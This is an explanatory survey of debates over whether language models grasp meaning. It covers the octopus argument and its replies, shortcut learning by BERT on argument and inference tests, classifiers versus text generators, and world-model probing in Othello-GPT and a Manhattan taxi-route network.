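Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, try to explain how a model's output could mean something even if the model has no beliefs or intentions and belongs to no community. They start with a page of a Shakespeare biography that falls into a faulty photocopier without anyone noticing. The word "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet. The copies have derived meaning, which comes from the biographer. This account does not challenge any of the three steps of the octopus argument, but it contradicts Bender and Koller's separate claim that O's messages had only the meaning that A read into them.

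Language models mostly write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying alone can't explain how their output could be meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that draws words at random from its training text. Each word still refers to what it did in the original, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence means nothing because the words came together by accident. A program that swaps the names in real sentences might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of a sentence that somebody meant.

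They think language models carry over intelligibility from their training text to their output. Grammar alone wouldn't make the output intelligible, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. As evidence, they point out that models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and that a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

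Lederman and Mahowald then look for cases this defence doesn't cover. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. Its answer described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier use.

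A defender can look elsewhere for a human intention, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates. People rate a model's answers during preference tuning, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this tuning could also produce meaningful text. The developers may have intended the model's words to mean something, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a version of this idea. But then a model built as a chatbot would produce meaningful text, while an identical model built only to measure the probability of sentences would not. The user's intentions can't supply the meaning, because a random process might have generated the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader's intentions the best option, but a reader would make equally good sense of letters that the wind had blown into the sand.

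They suggest that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it is a good way to explain and predict what it does. Someone who gives this view some credence should therefore take Marion Starlight as some evidence that GPT-4 has intentions. The evidence looks fairly weak, because the sentences around the name already single out Robespierre using ordinary borrowed words, and the name could be short for "whoever fits this description". Something still has to adopt the name for that purpose, but it's not obvious that this takes more than following the instruction in the prompt.

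### Meaning as a place among other words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill denied step 1 in 2022. They hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in how it relates to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role semantics. Many meaningful words don't refer to anything obvious that a person could point at. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the main replies to Bender and Koller, gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that don't rest directly on perception. If such words get most of their meaning from their relations to other words, then text is a good place to learn it, because people use those relations whenever they write.

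Bender and Koller had considered something like this and rejected it because it leaves out what people use language for. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, people on two planets draw the same conclusions from "This is water" but are talking about different liquids, so the links between words can't determine what the words refer to. Millière and Buckner list several other problems with applying conceptual role semantics to language models. Ned Block's version required the network of concepts to connect perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether statistical links between words are the right kind of link. "Thunder" often appears near "lightning", but a concept's role is supposed to include the inferences it is used in. And if meaning depends on the entire network, changing any part of it could change the meaning of every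 word.

The computer scientist Christopher Manning has defended a similar view with the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard one learns part of what the word means when told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt replies in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that the explanation works only for people who already understand "Indian" and "oboe". A learner who starts with no such words only gets more words they don't understand, as in Harnad's dictionary example.

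The conceptual role view is plausible for "prime number", where relations to other concepts may be all there is to know, but much less so for "rope". A learner that knew everything text can reveal about rope would know that people tie it, that it frays and that sailors use a lot of it. Bender and Koller object that the learner still couldn't pick out the rope from a row of objects.

### How much text gives away

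Some sentences reveal a little about meaning by comparing things. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" indicates that two descriptions fit one animal. Programmers make similar comparisons when they test their code. After setting x to 3, they may add a line asserting that x equals 3. Since most of the assertions people write are true, a reader could gradually work out what setting a variable does. Bender and Koller accept that such tests provide some grounding, but only for a learner built to recognise and interpret them.

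In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied what a perfect learner could learn about meaning by comparing expressions. The learner may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it gets a yes or a no but never the value itself. It succeeds if it can represent each expression internally in a way that shows, without further questions, which expressions have the same value in which contexts.

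In some languages, the learner can always work out which expressions mean the same thing. This is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one equal to the expression it is studying, and uses that string's position in the list as the expression's representation. "2+6" and "4+4" both get the position of "8", so the learner can tell that they are equal without learning what either one means.

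Learning meaning from text alone can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages, each with its own number M, which may be infinite and which the learner isn't told. One program checks whether some number n is less than M and prints the answer, and another just prints "True". Suppose the learner has asked whether the two agree for various values of n up to 1,000, and the answer was always yes. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the programs disagree when n reaches 1,001. The learner can ask about larger numbers, but it has to stop somewhere, and some finite M will always fit the answers so far. So no learner can succeed on every language in the family.

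Merrill and colleagues say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect English to be harder than code. Their standard also allows no mistakes, and people make mistakes in English too. A learner that could watch a limited number of these programs run, but couldn't look up M, would also fail, since every run up to 1,000 would print "True". The failure therefore seems to come as much from finite evidence as from the absence of grounding.

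A more recent result concerns what a particular speaker has in mind. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, borrow Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means that somebody should bring him one. They measure how uncertain a listener remains about the intended meaning M after receiving only the utterance U, and divide that uncertainty into two parts:

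H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

C is the context, which includes the physical situation and the earlier conversation. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains even for a listener who knows the context. The second is what the context reveals about the meaning beyond what the words do. Together they limit how often a system given only the words can recover the meaning. If speakers use a sentence half the time to ask about "you" and half the time to ask about "her", nobody who sees just the sentence can be right more than half the time, and more training text doesn't help.

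Cheng and Cotterell tested this in Mandarin, whose speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious. They took 904,996 short lines from television subtitles, about a fifth of them with a missing pronoun, and trained a small network to recover the pronoun from the internal activity of six language models. They calculated a ceiling on accuracy of roughly 93 percent. A crude rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" is right 85 percent of the time, and the models hardly improved on it. The three models also trained on images did no better.

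The ceiling applies to human readers too. Anyone who reads a line of dialogue without the scene or the previous line has to guess who it is about. A chatbot usually has the earlier conversation, which Cheng and Cotterell count as context. Their result is a good reason to doubt that isolated sentences reveal what speakers intend, but it doesn't show how much of the missing context other text can supply.

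### Colours, directions and the senses

Step 3 may also fail if the two sides of the relation have a similar shape. Someone with two maps of the same islands, one labelled in an unknown script, could match the islands by their outlines and distances and work out which label belongs to which island. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space, and words that people use in similar ways lie close together. Perhaps the distances between words resemble the distances between the things they refer to.

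Language models trained only on text can learn some of the similarities between colours from how people use words. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the arrangement of colour words in such models with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two corresponded well above chance, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) claims more broadly that language models' representations of words align with the representations inside vision models closely enough to retrieve visual concepts from text.

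Someone still has to connect a chart of this kind to the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tried this in 2022 with two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. They gave a model a few examples that tied a word such as "left" to a position in a simple grid written out as text, or a colour word to a numerical colour code. Then they asked about words that the examples had left out, such as "right". The smaller models struggled, while the largest could often place the new words as well. This supports Bender and Koller in one respect, because the model needed the examples. But it needed only a few, which is hard to explain unless it had already learned from text how directions and colours relate to each other.

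Language models match people less closely on things that people know through their bodies. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of more than 4,000 words with ratings from several large models. The models came closest to people on matters that don't depend on the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. They did worse on how strongly people experience the thing a word names through sight, smell or touch, and worst on which parts of the body people use to interact with it. Models also trained on images matched people more closely on the visual ratings. Text may be unable to convey such knowledge, or people may seldom write it down, and the ratings alone don't distinguish between these explanations. The ratings also measure only what a model reports, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that the model knows what a rose smells like.

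An old philosophical objection to explaining meaning by similar structure is that similarity is too easy to find. With enough freedom to choose the relations, almost any collection of things can be matched to any other of the same size. Søgaard replies that researchers who compare these spaces don't have that freedom, because they use a fixed measure of distance. This seems a good reply, but the researchers have both spaces to compare, while the octopus has only one. Until it glimpses the islands, the octopus can at most learn how things there are related, without being able to identify what those things are.

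### How the positions combine

Søgaard sorts the participants in the debate by what kinds of meaning they think a language model can have and where they think that meaning comes from. He finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth.

| Position | Relations among words | Reference through internal structure | Reference through links to people and texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
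| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | chatbots only |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes |

He places Searle, Bender and Koller in the first row, and Piantadosi and Hill in the second. The third row is for people who rely on structural evidence like the colour experiments. He places Mandelkern and Linzen in the fourth, along with Lederman and Mahowald. The fifth is for those who think a model's words come to refer only once people give it feedback.

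Søgaard suspects that the first two rows differ mostly in vocabulary. Models do well at synonyms, analogies and working out what follows from a sentence, and someone who calls this "syntax" may not disagree with someone who calls it "meaning". To get from the second row to the third, he points out that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by lining up the word spaces of two languages, without any translated examples. He argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words. Bender and Koller had drawn the opposite conclusion about this kind of machine translation in 2020, writing that if it ever became accurate, it would show that translating doesn't require understanding.

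Their reading is hard to rule out, because aligning two languages connects words with other words. Søgaard partly allows for this. He calls a connection to some other representation of the world, such as an image model's, "weak" reference, and a connection to the world itself "strong" reference. He claims good evidence only for weak reference.

His sixth position is attractive mainly because it no longer treats all words alike. A model could learn what "orange" means from its place between "red" and "yellow". But nobody could work out who "Peano" refers to from the structure of language, so the reference has to come from the chain of earlier speakers who used the name.

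The table also helps interpret the 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly over whether a text-only model could have some nontrivial understanding of language. A researcher in the second row, who thinks models master only the relations among words, could have answered either way, depending on whether they counted that as nontrivial understanding. The split therefore may not reflect a division over the octopus argument, even though answering yes comes close to denying Bender and Koller's conclusion.

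## BERT and the argument comprehension test: how classifiers differ from text generators

Bender and Koller's octopus kept a conversation going without knowing what any of its words referred to. Niven and Kao, two researchers in Taiwan, found that a real system had done well on a reasoning test in a similar way. Their 2019 paper, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined BERT, a Google language model that was then among the strongest at tests of language understanding. BERT is now a historical system, and its failures are a poor guide to what the chatbots of 2026 can do. Unlike a chatbot, it chose between fixed answers and wrote no text of its own. Whether that difference matters for understanding is a separate question from why BERT failed.

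### The missing premise

Most arguments depend on an unstated premise, which people who study arguments call a warrant. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" assumes that it is bad to get wet. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) presents a test in which a system receives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and must pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the same reason support the opposite claim.

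Niven and Kao trained BERT on 1,210 of these items 20 times, each time from a different random starting point. The best run got 77 percent of the test items right, and the median was 71 percent. People with no training in the task averaged 80 percent, and random guessing would get 50 percent. BERT's scores surprised Niven and Kao because the Google item seems to require knowing what a monopoly is and how redirection affects consumers' choices, and nobody had given BERT this knowledge for the task.

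They found that the wording of the warrants often revealed the right answer. Across the whole dataset, "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64 percent of items, and that warrant was the right one 61 percent of the time. Among the test items alone, it was right only 52 percent of the time, so "not" can't explain BERT's score by itself. But other common words, such as "is" and "do", and pairs such as "will not" also helped predict the right answer.

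To test how well BERT could do using only such cues, Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason and gave it just the two warrants. This left no argument to complete, but the best run still scored 71 percent. Restoring only the reason raised the best score by four points, and restoring only the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao added these gains to 71, got 77, and concluded that cues accounted for BERT's entire performance. The sum is less convincing than it looks, because the best of 20 runs depends partly on luck and the two gains need not be additive.

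Niven and Kao's balanced version of the test is much better evidence than the original. For every item, they added a copy with the claim reversed. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the same reason needs the warrant that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is right for one claim and wrong for the other, so its wording no longer favours either answer. BERT, still trained on the original items, got 53 percent at best and 50 percent on average. Niven and Kao wrote that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

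That seems right about the classifiers they trained. BERT might have learned more from better data, since a model can fit 1,210 items full of easy cues without learning much else. But the available evidence doesn't support this. Training on reversed items did lift BERT's score above chance, but Niven and Kao attribute the gain to new cues that linked the wording of claims to the wording of warrants.

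### Word overlap instead of inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a similar problem in a test with far more training data. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". After training on nearly 393,000 examples, BERT got about 84 percent of items right on the standard version. McCoy and colleagues suspected that it was answering yes whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. A system that does this will also wrongly answer yes when asked whether "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

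The HANS dataset contains 30,000 generated sentence pairs. The second sentence always reuses words from the first but follows from it in only half the pairs. The pairs test for three versions of the same shortcut, which is to assume that one sentence follows from another because they share words.

| What the shortcut accepts | First sentence | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of the same words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
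| Any unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Any complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

BERT and three older systems were nearly always right when the correct answer was yes. When it was no, they mostly scored below 10 percent, far worse than chance. BERT failed every item that swapped the subject and object. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76 percent and linguists 97 percent. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes or no, so their mistakes were probably of a different kind from the systems' mistakes.

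The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in which the word-overlap shortcut gave the right answer and only 261 in which it didn't. They also note that BERT did well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require distinguishing a sentence's subject from its object. The network therefore seems to have had the information it needed, but the trained classifier didn't use it, which is the standard difficulty for the model-based account of understanding.

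Adding 30,000 examples of the HANS type to the training data largely fixed the problem, and BERT also improved on a separate set of sentences comparing two things. But it did not always learn the general rule. When the researchers left passive sentences whose answer was yes out of the training data, BERT got all such sentences wrong, probably because it had learned that passive sentences meant no.

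In *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) cites both experiments alongside the octopus argument as evidence of how such models "beat" tests. The experiments support her argument by showing that a high score can come from form alone. But the retrained BERT had still seen only text and labels, so lack of contact with the world can't have caused its original failure on HANS.

Later results depend heavily on the model. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, with ordinary training, still gets 84.6 percent on the standard inference test but 9.5 percent on the overlap items in HANS whose answer is no. Larger models can do better. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested models with up to 405 billion weights on HANS and other inference tests. Most scores were poor without worked examples in the prompt and much better with even one. The researchers also checked 40 of the largest model's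 mistakes on the standard test and found some ambiguity in every one, so people might have disagreed about the answers too.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes the original warrant test among five argument reasoning tasks. GPT-4.1 did best of the eleven models tested, averaging 0.56 across the five tasks on a scale where 1 is perfect. The other four tasks involve spotting fallacies and classifying types of argument, so the average is only a rough guide to how well the model picks warrants.

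*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) is more informative about shortcuts. It uses chains of arguments in which each one attacks the one before. In a chain of two, the first argument fails, but adding a third defeats the second and restores the first. GPT-4o tended to accept the first argument whatever the chain's length, so it did relatively well on odd-numbered chains of up to 25 arguments and badly on even-numbered chains of four or more. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved all of them, and its explanations sometimes mentioned the odd-even pattern. Counting the arguments is also a shortcut, but it works for every chain of this kind, which makes it more like EQUATION, the program that calculates falling distances from Newton's formula, than like looking for the word "not".

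### One film review, two systems

In these experiments BERT was a classifier, a system that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. Pretraining had taught it to fill in words that engineers had hidden in a text. Niven and Kao then added a small layer that turned the network's final internal activity into a score for each warrant. BERT processed each warrant separately, together with the claim and the reason, and a standard formula turned the two scores into probabilities. For m labels with scores z₁ to zₘ, the formula is:

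p(label j | input) = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

Suppose engineers train a classifier to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", and somebody enters "The plot makes no sense, but I was never bored." If the classifier assigns a score of 1.5 to "positive" and 0 to "negative", the softmax formula converts these to 82 percent and 18 percent, and the program prints "positive". The engineers can test it on 1,000 reviews that people have already labelled. If it disagrees with the people on 80 of them, its error rate on reviews like these is 8 percent.

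A text generator can take the same review, along with a request to describe the reviewer's opinion. It also computes scores and turns them into probabilities with the same formula, but it has a score for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 of them. Each step is therefore a classification in which the labels are tokens. Repeated steps might produce "The", then "reviewer", then "enjoyed". As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

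p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here every probability also depends on the review and the request, so a generator differs from a classifier in its repetition rather than in the arithmetic of a single step. Each choice becomes part of the input for the next one, and the number of possible outputs grows enormously.

Suppose the generator writes, "The reviewer enjoyed the film despite its confusing plot and praised the lead actors." The review doesn't mention any actors, so most people would call that a mistake. "Confusing" is milder than "makes no sense", and people might disagree about whether the difference matters. Anyone measuring the error rate first has to decide what counts as a mistake and whether to count mistakes per answer or per statement. Published error rates for text generators usually come from asking questions with checkable answers or having judges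 rate the text, and they may not apply to other requests.

The two systems also differ in who decides what the output means. The engineers decided before training that the classifier's first output would stand for "positive", perhaps defined as four stars or more. They could have swapped the names of the outputs without changing anything else in the procedure. No specification gives a meaning for "praised the lead actors" in the generator's answer, so readers interpret it as they would any English sentence. Readers may not supply all the meaning, however, since the words may keep the reference they had in the training text, as Lederman and Mahowald argue.

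The same network can serve as a classifier or a text generator, so the two terms describe how people use a network at least as much as what is inside it. Madaan and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, gave each one a letter, and took the letter with the highest probability as the model's choice, so the model never had to write a sentence. The reward model in preference tuning also returns a score instead of text, although engineers often build it from a text generator.

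### Which string, and what word

In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, Bender (2023) describes generative AI as a classification or ranking system turned "inside-out". For decades, engineers used language models to judge which string was more plausible, but now they use them to predict which word comes next.

"Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound almost the same, so a speech recognition program that goes by sound may propose both. A language model can then pick the likelier one using only how common each phrase is in English, because the recording has limited the options. When a model writes a paragraph on its own, it has no recording to limit what it can write. If a system could only rank word sequences by plausibility, it would be useful for transcribing a doctor's notes but dangerous for writing them.

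The two questions are mathematically close, since multiplying next-word probabilities gives the plausibility of a whole string. Bender's contrast is about where the content comes from, so it is less sharp for a chatbot that searches for documents and then summarises them. The documents supply some of the content, much as the recording does. Bender allows for something like this herself. She considers four possible uses by patients and marks only one as verifiable, an interface to a database of vetted information.

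### A tumour classifier and a chatbot

Few people would say that a program understands cancer because it sorts scans into "malignant" and "benign". Many would be more tempted to say so of a chatbot that explains a diagnosis clearly and answers questions about it. The chatbot may understand no more than the classifier and only give a stronger impression of understanding. Bender takes roughly this view of language models, saying that when their output seems to make sense, "it's because we are making sense of it".

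A small change to the tumour classifier shows why this view is attractive. If engineers replaced the message "malignant, 93 percent" with "I'm sorry, but this looks malignant to me, and I'd like you to see a specialist soon," the network itself would not change, so it would understand exactly as much as before. But a patient who read the new message might well feel that something had understood the scan and cared about the result.

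The opposite answer is that the chatbot understands more because it can do more. If the patient asked why the scan looked malignant, or what would change if the tumour had spread, the classifier could add nothing to its one sentence. A good chatbot could answer both questions and then explain the answers to a child. On an ability-based account, this is a difference in understanding. A system can also rely on a single shortcut more easily in a labelling task. McCoy and colleagues mention an image classifier that labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training images usually appeared with people. One such cue seems less likely to be enough for a long conversation about cancer, though a large collection of them might be enough for some of it.

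Someone who cares most about grounding could rank the systems the other way round. The tumour classifier learned its labels from images of actual tumours, ideally with laboratory results to confirm the labels, while a model trained only on text learned about tumours only from what people wrote. By Bender and Koller's standard, there is a stronger case that the classifier connects "malignant" with something in the world, even if it connects no other word.

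When the chatbot gives a single fluent answer, there is a strong case that the systems differ only in the impression they make, because engineers could have written that answer in advance. The case is weaker for a long exchange with unexpected questions, because nobody could have prepared all the replies. The chatbot seems to understand more about cancer in the ability-based sense, but how much more depends on whether its answers hold up when somebody questions them.

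### Writing a story and answering questions about it

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared what models could write with what they could answer about the same kind of material. People who can write an expert text nearly always understand it, but the researchers suspected that this wasn't true of models. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including ones for dialogue, summaries and common sense.

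In one set of tests, a model first produced its own answer and then, separately, had to choose the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at producing answers and worse than people at choosing them. Models chose much less accurately when the wrong options were difficult to rule out. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the other options were obviously off topic, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high in both conditions.

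In another set of tests, the models answered questions about text they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. People answered such questions more accurately than the models did.

The scoring may explain part of the gap. A written answer counted as correct if a human judge accepted it, while a chosen answer had to match the listed answer. Many different summaries can satisfy a judge, and judges may miss small mistakes in a well-written one. But the researchers scored people's answers the same way, so the scoring can't easily explain why people and models differed. A larger weakness is that nobody tested people on texts they had written themselves. West and colleagues assumed people would do almost perfectly, which is plausible for a short story but less certain for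 a long technical document.

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, found a similar gap in later models. Each model explained a topic, wrote questions and answers based on its explanation, and then tried to answer the questions. The models explained topics better than they answered questions about their own explanations. Because the models also wrote the answer key, some apparent mistakes may have been errors in the key. Other researchers have found a related gap, in which models define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

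For simple facts, the gap is reversed, and models check answers better than they produce them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4, then one of OpenAI's flagship models, for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score about half the time. When asked whether a proposed score was correct, it accepted 80 percent of the right ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues point out that checking a fact usually means choosing between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", while producing an answer takes a series of choices from the whole vocabulary. People also recognise a name more easily than they recall it. By contrast, spotting a subtle mistake in a summary requires comparing it with an entire article, which may be why the models West and colleagues tested did so poorly at choosing.

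Davidson and colleagues also taught smaller models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers retrained them with a different answer, the models gave the new answer to open questions but confirmed both the old and new answers when asked whether each was correct. The retraining texts had never said that the old answer was wrong. A person who knew that the new answer had replaced the old one would reject the old one, so the models had learned to give the new answer without learning everything that followed from it.

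## Othello-GPT and the Manhattan taxi model: whether predicting sequences builds a model of the world

Ilya Sutskever has claimed that a network must learn a model of the world to predict text well. This is hard to test on a chatbot because nobody can write down a correct model of everything on the internet. Several groups have therefore trained small networks on sequences from domains with known rules, such as a board game, a city's streets and the orbits of planets. They can then compare what is inside the network, or what its outputs imply, with the actual board, map or force.

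### Probes, interventions and errors

As a network processes a sequence, each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to read one fact from these numbers, such as whether a certain square holds a black disc. If the probe is accurate on new games, the information is present in the network. But even an untrained network passes on some information about its input, and a powerful probe can work out the fact itself from that information. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison, and success is more convincing with a simple probe.

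A network may also contain information without using it. To test whether it does use it, researchers make a causal intervention. They change the internal activity until the probe indicates a different fact, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes to match that fact.

Even information that a system uses may not be a representation. A representation can be inaccurate, as a map is when it doesn't match the streets it is supposed to show. A dent in a car door carries information about the post that the car hit and affects how the door opens, but it isn't supposed to match the post, so no mismatch would be an error. Calling part of a network a representation of an Othello board therefore requires a standard of correctness. The rules of the game give researchers an obvious one, but it is less clear that it applies to the network, because training corrects the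 network's predictions about moves and never corrects it for getting a square wrong.

### Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. Whether a move is legal can depend on discs at the far end of the board.

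In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT only on lists of Othello moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square where players can put a disc. The researchers did not give the network the rules, the shape of the board or any information about which squares are next to each other. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction was illegal about 5 percent of the time for the championship version and 0.01 percent for the random-move version, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network.

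Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them all. The researchers also tested for memorisation by retraining it without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on unfamiliar games rose only to 0.02 percent.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which add up the network's internal values using fixed weights, got at least a fifth of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe misclassified 1.7 percent of squares at its best layer, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained network.

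Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the network's internal activity in small steps until the probe reported a different state for it. They had to repeat this at several layers. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, presumably by recalculating it from the earlier moves. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrongly included or missing move as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On altered boards that no series of legal moves can produce, the average was 0.06. The network had never seen a game leading to such a board, so memorised games can't explain its predictions there.

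The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network instead tracks which discs belong to the player about to move and which belong to the opponent. This makes sense for a network that has to predict moves for both sides, because the same rule then works for each. Linear probes trained to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent for the earlier probes.

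Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal activity. This produced 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the change. The result strengthens the case that the network represents the board, since a linear probe can do little to work out the board by itself. It is also a reason for caution about negative results, because a probe can fail when researchers look for the right information in the wrong form.

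From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often arrived at the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which doesn't fit the simple account in which it first works out the board and then picks legal moves. Late in a game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so simpler shortcuts may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in those positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and shortcuts.

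Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* by training seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven models learned the layout of the board and that their learned board features were very similar. In November 2026, *From States to Dynamics* used the original network to study how to detect rule violations.

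### A board built from local rules

The philosophy paper *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello-GPT to illustrate what it means for a network to understand a target. It takes the target to be the game's dynamics, meaning how each move changes the board and which moves are legal. Understanding these dynamics requires more than tracking the current position, since a network could track the position accurately without having anything like the general rule for updating it.

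*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 attempt to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT, reports that it seems to compute the board by combining many rules of thumb, each for a small part of the board. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also goes wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct the error.

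The network picks legal moves in a similar way. Single neurons in three of the later layers almost perfectly detect about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, probably because edges and corners are more likely to be legal late in a game. A 2025 follow-up, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such neurons. The 2024 team could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact method, but guessed that it doesn't.

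These findings are consistent with Othello-GPT representing the position. The local rules together produce an accurate board, and the interventions show that the network uses it. But nothing the team found corresponds to the short, general rule that trapped discs change colour. Somebody who knows that rule can play on a larger board, whereas a rule about A4, B4, C4 and D4 applies only to those squares. Othello-GPT therefore falls somewhere between LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, and EQUATION, the program that uses Newton's formula.

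Othello-GPT may rely on local rules because of its design. A person can follow a game by updating the board after every move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers for up to 60 moves and can't feed the finished board from one move into the calculation for the next. A reader who commented on the report thought the local rules might be close to the best possible method for such a network. If so, finding them in Othello-GPT is only weak evidence of what a network with a different design would learn.

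### Why correct turns are weak evidence of a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that researchers should not infer a world model from a high rate of legal moves. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picked columns at random, without seeing the board, would make a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because a column is almost never full. A model that predicts legal moves almost perfectly may therefore have recovered almost nothing of the rules, although perfect prediction would guarantee that it had recovered them.

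The researchers propose two other tests, which they tried on networks trained to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes on a map of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

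The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest ones. A linear probe could identify the current junction from the internal activity more than 90 percent of the time.

In the first new test, Vafa and colleagues gave a network two routes to the same junction, with the same final destination. The possible continuations are identical, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same ones after both routes. The second test used routes to different junctions. If a continuation is possible from only one of them, the network should allow it there and reject it from the other. The researchers ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, using board positions instead of junctions. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's choices with other legal ones.

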